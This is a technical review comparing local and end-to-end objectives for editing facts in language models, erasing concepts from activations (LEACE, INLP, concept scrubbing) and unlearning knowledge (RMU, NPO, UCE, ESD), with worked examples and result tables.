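DOW-KE's larger lead on ZsRE is hard to interpret. Specificity on this dataset is the share of unrelated questions that the model answers correctly. The unedited models score about 32%, 27% and 24%, and editing with DOW-KE raises these scores to 34%, 35% and 29%. Protecting old knowledge can't explain this improvement, but training on short answers may have taught the models something about the format. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, which depends most on its lowest component, these few points of specificity make up most of DOW-KE's lead. Its gains over BLUE on rephrasings are smaller, at 2.5 to 5.7 points,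 but easier to trust.

On CounterFact, the lead over BLUE is small enough to depend on tuning. Chen and colleagues varied the share $\tau$ of ordinary keys that DOW-KE protects in Llama-3-8B, leaving out the rule about gradients:

| Protected share $\tau$ | Generalization | Specificity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 97.45 | 71.59 | 87.6 |
| 0.5 | 97.12 | 76.98 | 90.1 |
| 0.6 | 95.62 | 80.24 | 91.1 |
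| 0.7 | 94.74 | 84.63 | 92.6 |

DOW-KE leads BLUE by 1.45 points, but the combined score varies by 5 points. The comparison also omits LOKI, breadth-first fine-tuning, and MEMIT with BLUE. If the scores that Li and colleagues list for MEMIT with BLUE on Llama-3-8B are correct, their harmonic mean is 92.0, which is higher than DOW-KE's 90.79.

### The comparison at matched specificity

An editor can usually gain generalization by giving up specificity, so methods are best compared at equal specificity. Chen and colleagues make this comparison for CounterFact on Llama-3-8B. AlphaEdit, using the same rule as DOW-KE to choose protected directions, reached a generalization of 90.05 at a specificity of 77.59. Training the weights on the output loss, with the update multiplied by 1.2 after training, reached a generalization of 95.58 at a specificity of 77.85.

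Building the protection into training then raised specificity to 80.24 with generalization almost unchanged. The gradient rule raised generalization by another point but lowered specificity by 1.4 points, so the combined score fell slightly. Chen and colleagues keep the rule anyway because it ties each edit more closely to its subject.

The 5.5-point gain at equal specificity is the best evidence here that an end-to-end objective improves fact edits. But the baseline divides the gap among five layers, the weakest kind of local fit. The experiment doesn't show by how much DOW-KE would beat BLUE or forward replay at equal specificity.

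It also does not show that the layers need joint training, because DOW-KE both changes where the loss is computed and trains all the layers together. An editor that trained one layer after another on the output loss would separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues suggest that joint training lets some layers compensate for poor transmission from others, but say they did not test this separately.

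### LOKI frees more of the update

*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026), which appeared shortly before DOW-KE, also omits the anchor. It stores one fact at a time by gradient descent on the output loss, and differs from DOW-KE in how it chooses layers and protects old facts.

For each fact, LOKI scores every layer by how strongly its hidden activations depend on the network's final activations, minus how strongly they depend on the input. It then edits the few layers with the highest scores. In Llama-3-8B, it mostly edited later layers, whereas MEMIT and AlphaEdit always edit layers 4 to 8.

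To protect old facts, LOKI looks only at the weights. The second matrix of an MLP block in Llama-3-8B takes 14,336 inputs and produces 4,096 outputs, so there are at least 10,240 input directions that it ignores. LOKI allows the update to respond only to these directions:

$$W \Delta^{\top} = 0.$$

Eskandar and colleagues argue that directions the training data never used must be among the ignored ones. Even if so, the training data may have used some of the ignored directions too. An ordinary key can have a component along an ignored direction, which has no effect until an edit makes the layer respond to it. The constraint is therefore a plausible heuristic but not a guarantee. Measurements give it some support. At layer 4, the directions LOKI may use were at a distance of 2.42 from those AlphaEdit leaves open, compared with 4.28 for a random set.

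In DOW-KE's terms, LOKI trains both what the edit writes and which inputs trigger it. This extra freedom lets LOKI adapt to any fact, but may also let it fit the exact wording of the prompt.

The ablation after 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B suggests that this happens. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
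| AlphaEdit | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| LOKI on AlphaEdit's layers | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| LOKI without the projection | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| LOKI | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

When LOKI edits AlphaEdit's layers, its mean score is about the same as AlphaEdit's, but its generalization is much lower. (AlphaEdit's generalization is oddly higher than its efficacy, so that row may contain an error.) LOKI's advantage therefore depends on editing other layers, and removing the anchor isn't enough to produce it. DOW-KE did improve generalization on AlphaEdit's layers, perhaps partly because its fixed $B$ ties each update to a key averaged over several contexts.

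LOKI's lead also grows with the number of edits. After 100 edits, its mean was 0.92 and AlphaEdit's was 0.90. On a dataset of corrections to hallucinated text, AlphaEdit collapsed after 600 edits, with a perplexity above 9,000 on the corrected text, while LOKI's was 1.14. But on a third dataset, which tests edits in unfamiliar contexts, LOKI preserved other knowledge less well than AlphaEdit after 75 edits to GPT-J (0.81 against 0.97).

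### Stale statistics in long sequences

Editing facts in sequence usually works less well than editing them in one batch. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show that for a single layer it doesn't have to. They keep two running sums,

$$M_j = \lambda_2 K_0K_0^{\top} + \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{j} k_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad N_j = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{j} r_i k_i^{\top},$$

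where $k_i$ is the key of the $i$-th fact, $r_i$ is its residual under the original weights, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight new facts against old ones. Setting the weights to $W_0 + N_jM_j^{-1}$ after each edit gives exactly the weights that a single batch of all $j$ facts would give.

This works only if the stored keys and residuals remain valid. When a method edits several layers, each new edit to an early layer changes the keys that reach the later ones. The sums for those later layers then include statistics from activations the model no longer produces.

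The paper measures the damage with 10,000 facts in Qwen3-8B. The last row fits each layer to its own objective, as if the others did not matter. Each cell gives success on the edited prompt, generalization and specificity, all by stricter tests than AlphaEdit's CounterFact metrics:

| Procedure | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| One batch, dependent layers | 92.1 / 50.1 / 8.5 | 91.3 / 85.9 / 36.9 |
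| Sequence, dependent layers, targets from the original model | 89.7 / 48.2 / 9.0 | 88.8 / 83.7 / 37.4 |
| Sequence, dependent layers, targets from the current model | 93.8 / 48.1 / 8.3 | 98.3 / 89.9 / 37.8 |
| Sequence, independent layers | 91.3 / 49.0 / 8.8 | 90.9 / 84.5 / 37.2 |

Sequential editing with targets from the original model scored about 2.5 points lower on success than batch editing. Computing each new target on the current model more than made up for this loss, apart from a small drop in generalization on CounterFact. This fix is still local because no gradient from the output reaches the weights.

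Independent layers came within about 1.5 points of the batch on every measure. In this model, it made little difference whether the fits accounted for one another, but accounting for earlier edits mattered a great deal. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* reports that methods that ignore earlier edits typically degrade within a few hundred steps. This is a reason to doubt that BLUE's large gains for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B come mainly from better layer targets. AlphaEdit, which accounts for earlier edits, had much less to gain.

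### What each method costs

Most of these editors spend much of their time searching for targets. BLUE needs two searches per fact instead of one, and Liu and colleagues criticize it for doubling the search time. Yet when Li and colleagues timed 300 single edits, BLUE was faster than the original method in nearly every case, and it reduced MEMIT's peak memory on Llama-3-8B from 37.1 to 36.4 GB. These findings can both hold because BLUE solves for new weights at two layers instead of five, which saves a lot of time when facts are edited one at a time. In a large batch, the searches should take most of the time, because their number grows with the number of facts.

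Forward replay takes almost the same compute as MEMIT, since it adds only a forward pass through four layers. Chen and colleagues give no timings for DOW-KE in their main paper. Each DOW-KE training step backpropagates to the first edited layer. All the facts in a batch share the same update, so DOW-KE can't process them one by one as a target search can.

All of these methods except LOKI also need statistics about ordinary keys. Eskandar and colleagues report that computing these statistics for Llama-3-8B takes about 56 hours on one A100 GPU. Spread over 10,000 edits, that adds about 20 seconds to each. In their test, LOKI took 17.6 seconds per edit, while AlphaEdit took 20.2 seconds plus the time to compute the statistics.

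## Does erasing a concept at each layer erase it from the network?

Concept erasure requires that classifiers of a certain kind be unable to detect the concept after the edit. A formula can meet this condition exactly at one layer, whereas steering maps and fact edits usually miss their targets by some amount. But the concept may become detectable again at the next layer.

### Linear erasure and the LEACE formula

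A linear classifier scores an activation by taking a weighted sum of its coordinates. *LEACE* (2023) defines a concept as linearly erased if no such classifier achieves a lower loss than a constant guess that ignores the activation. The loss can be any convex function of the score, such as cross-entropy. The paper proves that this happens exactly when all classes have the same mean activation, or equivalently when no coordinate is correlated with the class label. Equal means are sufficient because replacing every activation with its class mean can't raise a linear classifier's loss, and if the means are equal, the classifier then gives every activation the same score, which is no better than a constant guess.

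Many affine maps (a matrix plus a constant shift) make the means equal. The paper's method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), picks the one that changes the activations least. For a concept with a single numerical label, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, write it as

$$r(x) = x - \sigma\,\frac{\sigma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\sigma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\sigma}.$$

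Here $\mu$ is the mean activation, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and $\sigma$ is the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the label. The fraction is a number that measures how strongly $x$ indicates the concept, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of $\sigma$ from $x$. The edited activations then have covariance $\sigma - \sigma = 0$ with the label. With several classes, LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out all directions in which the class means differ, and reverses the rescaling.

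The paper's two-dimensional example has a first coordinate and a label that are each $-1$ or $1$ at random, and a second coordinate that is their sum. So $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = (0, 1)$ and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\sigma = (-1, 1), \qquad r(x) = x - (x_2 - x_1)\,(0, 1) = (x_1, x_1).$$

| Activation | Label | After LEACE | After setting $x_2$ to zero |
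|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

Both edits erase the label. Setting $x_2$ to zero, which is an orthogonal projection, causes a mean squared change of 2. LEACE causes a mean squared change of only 1 because it keeps what $x_2$ shares with $x_1$.

### The smallest change at the layer and at the output

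LEACE minimizes more than ordinary squared distance. The same map also minimizes every weighted version of it,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(X)-X)^{\top} M\,(r(X)-X)\big],$$

where $M$ can be any fixed matrix for which this quantity is never negative. To first order, an edit's squared effect at a later layer has this form, with $M = J^{\top}J$. If all later layers were linear, $J$ would be the same for every input, and LEACE would minimize the change in the output too. Local and downstream objectives disagreed in the earlier example because the shift $t(1,1)$ had to trade one coordinate off against the other. An affine eraser can choose each coordinate of its result separately, so it faces no such trade-off.

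This argument fails for nonlinear layers. Suppose the next layer computes $\max(0, x_2 - 1)$, which gives 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the four activations. After LEACE it gives 0 for all of them, a mean squared change of 0.25. The map $(x_1, 1.5x_1)$ also erases the label. It changes the activations more than LEACE (1.25 against 1), but the outputs become 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, a change of 0.125. So the smallest edit at the layer does not always change the output least. *OrthoEraser* (2026), which uses a projection at one layer to remove concepts from image generators, likewise treats that projection as only a first-order approximation.

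A small change isn't always the most useful one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a linear eraser that preserves the covariance between the activations and the label of a task the developer cares about.

### How an erased concept comes back

Equal means leave other differences between classes in place. Suppose a one-number activation is $-1$ or $1$ for class A and $-3$ or $3$ for class B. Both means are 0, so the concept is linearly erased. A ReLU layer can compute $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) = |x|$, which is 1 for class A and 3 for class B, and a linear classifier can then separate the classes perfectly. (The guarantee covers loss, not accuracy. Even before the ReLU layer, a threshold at 2 classifies three of the four values correctly.)

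Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that an erased concept became linearly readable again in DINOv2, an image model that they were training to classify birds. They used LEACE at layer 9 to erase whether the background was land or water. A newly fitted linear classifier at that layer scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but a nonlinear one scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear classifiers could detect the background again. LEACE had made the mean activations for land and water equal, but the two sets of activations still spread around that mean in different directions. The model was training with the eraser in place and may have adapted to it, so we can't infer from this result how fully a frozen model would recover a concept.

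Zhang and colleagues used AION-1, a frozen model that makes predictions about galaxies. After the first of its twelve blocks, they erased a measure of how spread out each galaxy is. The share of this measure's variance that a linear probe could explain fell from 0.903 to 0. After the second block's attention step, it was back at 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model. Nonlinear traces of the concept could explain this recovery. Individual tokens could also still have carried the concept linearly, because the researchers fitted the eraser to activations averaged over all token positions, and attention doesn't weight tokens equally.

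The erasure still had a lasting effect. At the end of the encoder, a linear probe for redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance, explained 0.865 of the variance, compared with 0.918 without erasure and 0.908 with an eraser fitted to shuffled labels. A linear probe can therefore recover an erased concept almost completely even when the edit has permanently damaged other information.

Refitting a single readout after erasure can also bring back part of a concept's influence. *LEACE* describes a test on BERT, an older language model, in which a classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's representations of their short biographies. Erasing gender from those representations reduced the typical difference in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy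 to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158.

Nonlinear erasers can also reduce the nonlinear traces of a concept. In one comparison in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a classifier identified the concept 88.0% of the time before LEACE and 84.5% after it, where guessing gives 50%. Two nonlinear erasers brought this down to 53.7%, while lowering accuracy on the main task by about two points. But *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) points out that existing nonlinear methods offer limited guarantees that the concept is gone, and proposes an autoencoder with guarantees that hold under certain conditions on the data.

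*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) derives a formula that equalizes the covariances of the classes as well as their means, and applies it to image datasets before training networks on them. Some modern networks learned slowly for about 16 epochs, then improved abruptly and ended with a lower loss than on the original images. The formula applies a different map to each class, and the networks had probably learned to recognize the traces of those maps. LEACE, which applies the same map to all classes, slowed learning in every case.

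### Iterative projection

Before LEACE, researchers often used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail. In the two-dimensional example, the first classifier uses the direction $(-1, 1)$, which separates the labels perfectly. Projecting it out leaves the points at $1.5$, $0.5$, $-0.5$ and $-1.5$ times $(1, 1)$. These values are still correlated with the label, so a second round projects out $(1, 1)$ too, which removes everything, including the harmless first coordinate.

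Something similar happens in real models. When INLP was used to erase part of speech at one layer of BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, nearly half the total, and classifiers still did better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 dimensions for the same task. The damage from INLP also changed where erasure had its largest effect on word prediction, which was layer 6 with INLP and layer 11 with LEACE. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) had already shown that INLP harms useful parts of the representation unrelated to the concept. According to *LEACE*, using INLP at several layers reduces a transformer's output to gibberish, so earlier studies edited one layer at a time.

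### Concept scrubbing

Because later blocks can make a concept linear again, *LEACE* proposes erasing it at every layer, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing:

1. Run labeled text to the input of the first block and fit LEACE to the activations there.
2. Apply this eraser to the activations and run the block on the result.
3. Fit a new eraser to the activations that now reach the second block, apply it, and run that block.
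4. Continue to the last block.

Rodríguez and colleagues use this order for sequential steering maps. It needs no gradients, but storing the activations took up to 500 GB. Recomputing them for each layer avoids the storage, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

Independent fits would lose the guarantee, because an eraser removes only the covariance it was fitted to. Suppose the two coordinates at block 2 of the unedited network are uncorrelated and their covariance with the concept is $\sigma = (1, 0)$. An independent fit then deletes the first coordinate. But once an eraser acts before block 1, that block may rebuild the concept from nonlinear traces in a new direction, such as $\sigma' = (0.5, 0.5)$. The old eraser leaves $(0, 0.5)$, so a linear classifier can detect the concept again. *LEACE* makes this argument in general terms but doesn't measure how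 much of a concept independent fits leave behind.

A sequential fit measures $\sigma'$ and removes all of it. Later erasers don't change earlier activations, so the condition holds at every edited layer of the finished network, at least on the text used for fitting. Joint fitting can't improve on this guarantee, so its only possible advantage is meeting the same condition with less damage to the model.

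In the paper's experiments, the erasers act on the normalized copy of the activations that each block reads, so the residual stream still carries the concept past the blocks. The erasers guarantee only that no block receives the concept in linear form, which is weaker than removing it from the network. A block can also rebuild the concept internally before the next eraser acts.

Errors could still build up across layers. At certain layers in some models, scrubbing made the activations grow until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE sends $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 times as long. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) proves that a linear map that removes one direction and preserves another must lengthen some vector by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two directions. With $\rho = 0.9$, the minimum factor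 is 2.3.

An exact LEACE map can't increase the total variance of the data it was fitted on, because the part it removes is uncorrelated with the part it keeps. The growth therefore probably came from rounding errors or from tokens unlike those in the sample. The remedy was to mix LEACE with an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector, whenever the calculated variance increased. The mixture still erases the concept, but it changes the layer's activations more than LEACE alone would, in order to keep later layers stable.

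### The part-of-speech experiment

*LEACE* tests scrubbing on seven language models by erasing part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the input to every block. A tagging program labeled the words, and the researchers used about four million tokens for fitting and as many for evaluation. One control erased random directions, as many as the concept occupied. The comparison method, SAL (spectral attribute removal), gives the same linear guarantee as LEACE but uses an orthogonal projection. The table shows the loss in bits per byte of text. (Raising 2 to this number gives the perplexity per byte, so a rise from 0.69 to 1.73 is a rise in perplexity from 1.6 to 3.3.)

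| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

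Random erasure barely mattered, while LEACE added between 1.0 and 2.9 bits, so the models depend far more on the directions that separate parts of speech than on random ones. LEACE doesn't always do more damage than random erasure. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) used it to erase information about a text's language, and a language classifier fell from at least 99% accuracy to chance. Performance at matching images to text changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, no more than under random erasure.

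The size of the increase in loss is a poor measure of how much the models use part of speech. LEACE and SAL erase the same linear information, yet their losses differ by 0.6 to 1.5 bits, so much of SAL's effect must be damage to other things. Some of LEACE's effect probably is too. Three of the scrubbed Pythia models did worse than a baseline that predicts from word frequencies alone, which should not happen to a model that has lost only part-of-speech information. Random directions are also a weak control for this damage, since they probably carry much less of the activations' variance than directions that separate nouns from verbs.

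The increase could also understate the models' reliance on part of speech, because the blocks may still use nonlinear traces of it and the output layer may still read it from the residual stream. The experiment measures only the loss, so it doesn't show whether the scrubbed models confuse nouns with verbs. *LEACE* calls for tests on narrower concepts with behavioral measures.

### Training erasers across layers

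Scrubbing could instead train all the erasers together to minimize the language model's loss, while still requiring equal class means at every layer. As with any joint fit, the loss on the fitting data could be no higher than the sequential solution's. For LLaMA 7B, the drop below 1.73 bits would show how much of the damage was avoidable. But this objective would also favor erasers that leave nonlinear traces of the concept for later blocks to use, so training might need an adversary to detect them.

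No published experiment appears to compare concept scrubbing with erasure maps trained jointly across layers. The closest joint method, the older *Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023), trains the network itself rather than erasure maps. It fits a linear classifier for the concept at each of several layers and adds the squared lengths of the classifiers' weight vectors to the task loss, which pushes the network toward activations from which the concept is hard to predict. In tests on digit images with background stripes that indicated the correct answer, penalizing only the second-to-last layer produced up to 98% accuracy on ordinary digits in two networks but 84% in a third, which had much wider middle layers. Adding the widest of those layers to the penalty raised the third network's accuracy to about 98%.

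Adversarial training adds little at a single layer. RLACE trains a projection against a linear classifier, and *LEACE* reports that RLACE came close to LEACE's result on BERT but took around 100 times as long. Letting the network and the eraser adapt to each other may help more. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) refits LEACE every five epochs while the encoder trains, and reports a gain over fitting LEACE once after training. However, its system erases the concept from only one representation.

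Research on image generators allows a comparison between formulas and adversarial training, but its goal is to stop a model from producing a concept, which is closer to removing knowledge from weights than to scrubbing. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) describes Receler, which adds a small eraser after every cross-attention layer and trains it with prompts designed to bring the concept back. *SPEED* (2025) reports that adversarially trained methods erase nudity effectively but require an extremely large amount of computation. Its own method requires less, and adding adversarial training to it lowered the success rate from 0.75 to 0.45 for an attack with full access to the model.

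Fel and colleagues compared LEACE at one layer with a downstream objective, which penalized the effect that changing the background at layer 9 of DINOv2 had on the model's answer. In the training images, the background always matched the type of bird, so ordinary training reached only 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. The penalties raised this to between 85.9% and 93.8% and outperformed LEACE and INLP at the same layer, while the original linear classifier could still detect the background almost perfectly. The comparison doesn't isolate the choice of loss, because the penalties changed the whole network rather than just a map at one layer, but it does show that a network can stop relying on a concept without erasing it.

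## How do local and end-to-end objectives compare for removing knowledge from weights?

Developers sometimes want a model to lose a whole body of knowledge, such as material that could help someone build a weapon. Researchers call this unlearning. No formula guarantees it in the way that LEACE guarantees linear erasure, so most methods retrain some of the weights by gradient descent. They use a forget set of text on the unwanted topic and a retain set of ordinary text, and they minimize

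$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two aims. Some methods measure these losses at a layer inside the model and others at its output.

### A loss at one layer

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a method of the first kind, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It also introduced WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which consists of multiple-choice questions on topics close to hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. RMU chooses one layer $\ell$ and uses the losses

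$$\mathcal L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb E_{x \in \text{forget}} \left\| h_\ell(x) - c\,u \right\|^2, \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb E_{x \in \text{retain}} \left\| h_\ell(x) - h^0_\ell(x) \right\|^2.$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation in the edited model, $h^0_\ell(x)$ is the activation in the original, $u$ is a random vector, and $c$ sets the length of the target. The first loss pushes activations on forget texts towards one arbitrary point, and the second keeps activations on retain texts near their original values.

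RMU trains only the MLP blocks in layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$. For Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers, $\ell$ is 7. The loss is local to layer $\ell$ but one or two layers downstream of the other two, and all three layers train jointly. RMU is therefore not a purely local fit, but nothing after layer $\ell$ affects it.

An earlier version of RMU, called CUT, pushed activations toward those of a novice, using a direction computed from the difference between prompts that called the model a novice and prompts that called it an expert. Further tests showed that the direction didn't matter and that CUT worked by making the activations longer, so RMU replaced the novice direction with a random one. This makes sense because later blocks normalize their inputs. If every forget text produces nearly the same long vector, those blocks receive little information about which question the user asked.

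On Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%. Guessing gives 25% on both. Accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that RMU performs equally well. Two methods with output losses did worse: SCRUB left biology accuracy at 45.2% with MMLU at 53.7%, and LLMU left it at 59.5% with MMLU at 45.2%. Neither was an ideal comparison, however. SCRUB came from image classification, and other researchers had found that it does poorly when it is given only a small part of the relevant training data, as it was here.

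RMU also removed too much. Accuracy fell sharply on introductory virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the forget sets. In another test, removing international and professional law from Zephyr-7B cut accuracy on jurisprudence from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics cut accuracy on econometrics less, from 45.6% to 41.2%.

### Losses on the output

The simplest output loss reverses ordinary training. Gradient ascent minimizes the log-probability that the model gives to the forget texts, and gradient difference adds the usual training loss on the retain set:

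$$\mathcal L_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The first term has no minimum, because a log-probability can fall forever. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that gradient ascent used alone soon destroys a model. Each step can change the output by a constant amount, even when the model has already stopped giving the unwanted response.

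Their alternative, NPO, compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Differentiating gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

$$\nabla \mathcal L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

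The weight starts at 1, when $r = 1$, and shrinks as the response becomes less likely. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Suppose that each step lowers $\log r$ by this weight, and that $\beta = 0.1$. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered $\log r$ by 1,000 and NPO by about 53. After 10,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered it by 10,000 and NPO by about 76. NPO still has no finite target, but it moves away from the original model far more slowly than gradient ascent does.

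Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model is first trained on the biographies of 200 invented authors and then made to forget some of them. Earlier methods struggled to remove 10% of the authors without badly damaging the model. NPO with a retain loss gave reasonable results when removing 50% or more.

### NPO and RMU on the same models

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The main methods shared a biosecurity forget set, a retain set from Wikipedia and the same number of updates. Besides multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP, the researchers measured how often the model's free-form answer implied the correct one. They then repeated the comparison of NPO with RMU on Qwen2.5-14B. All scores are percentages, and only the first two rows should be low:

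| Test | Llama, NPO | Llama, RMU | Qwen, NPO | Qwen, RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed topic, multiple choice | 28 | 27 | 36 | 32 |
| Removed topic, free-form answers | 2 | 16 | 28 | 34 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 46 | 60 | 72 | 76 |
| Math, multiple choice (MathQA) | – | – | 51 | 53 |
| Math, written answers (GSM8K) | – | – | 0 | 90 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | – | – | 14 | 45 |

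On multiple-choice questions, the two objectives removed about the same amount of knowledge. NPO looks much better on Llama's free-form answers, where it lowered the score from 70% to almost zero, as did gradient difference (3%). But in one example the NPO model only repeated a meaningless string, and gibberish passes a test of forgetting just as it passes a test of toxicity. In Qwen, NPO left multiple-choice math almost intact but reduced written math to zero, so multiple-choice tests can miss this damage.

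Fan and colleagues also varied the strength of three methods. When general ability remained reasonably high, RMU removed more knowledge than SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the frozen model. SimNPO could remove more than RMU at its strongest, but only with a much greater loss of general ability. This comparison across strengths is better evidence for RMU than the table, which tests each method at a single setting.

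### How much the location of the loss explains

Other differences between NPO and RMU could explain much of this result. RMU changes three MLP blocks, or about 7% of the weights in Llama-3-8B, while NPO usually fine-tunes the whole model. A test that isolated the objective would train the same three blocks with each loss.

The retain losses differ too. RMU leaves every layer after $\ell$ unchanged, so if it preserves the activations at layer $\ell$ exactly, it also preserves the output exactly. NPO's retain loss only trains the model to keep predicting Wikipedia text well. A model can do that and still lose the ability to follow instructions or work through math problems, the tasks on which NPO did worst.

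NPO's forget loss also specifies what the model should not write without specifying what it should write instead. Another method in the study, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses an output loss that favors a refusal over the real answer. DPO kept written math and instruction following close to the original model's level, but its free-form answers still implied the correct answer 24% of the time, and it removed less knowledge than NPO or RMU on multiple-choice questions. An output loss therefore doesn't have to ruin a model's writing, and NPO's damage probably comes more from its lack of a target than from where it measures the loss.

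### Two ways to edit an image generator

Researchers have compared a local formula with gradient training more often in image generators. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and runs a network called a denoiser many times, removing some noise at each step. In each of the denoiser's cross-attention layers, two weight matrices turn the prompt's text vectors into keys and values, which guide the picture.

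Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes these two matrices with a formula, much like the least-squares weight updates in fact editing. To erase "cat," it changes the matrices so that the text vector for "cat" produces the outputs of something else, such as an empty prompt, while preserving their outputs for a list of other concepts. UCE edits many layers, but unlike in MEMIT, editing one layer doesn't change the inputs to the matrices edited in later layers, because every cross-attention layer receives its text vectors directly from the text encoder. Fitting the matrices independently or sequentially therefore gives the same result.

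Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains the denoiser instead. At a random denoising step, it compares the denoiser's predictions with and without the concept in the prompt, treats the difference as the concept's effect, and fine-tunes the weights to remove it. Gradients pass back from the denoiser's output, so ESD can account for how the denoiser's layers interact. However, the loss covers only one denoising step at a time, so it is end-to-end for the denoiser but not for the finished image.

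### What EraseBench measures

EraseBench, the benchmark in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tests whether erasing one concept damages related ones. It contains over 100 concepts in four groups: objects that look alike, artists with similar styles, broader and narrower categories, and pairs such as sun and moon. For each erased concept, the researchers used more than ten prompts per related concept and generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to check whether each image showed what its prompt described.

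These are the shares of images that CLIP recognized after "cat" had been erased:

| Prompt | Unedited | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (erased) | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Kitten | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Tabby | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| British shorthair | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Panther | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Lynx | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Tiger | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

ESD erased cats more thoroughly under every name, but it also halved recognition of panthers. That looks like a difference in strength, as when a larger fact edit generalizes better but is less specific. Lynx and tiger don't fit, because ESD preserved them slightly better than UCE did. Sheep were a clearer exception. After "goat" was erased, CLIP recognized 69% of them with ESD and only 37% with UCE. Neither method affected houses or hot air balloons.

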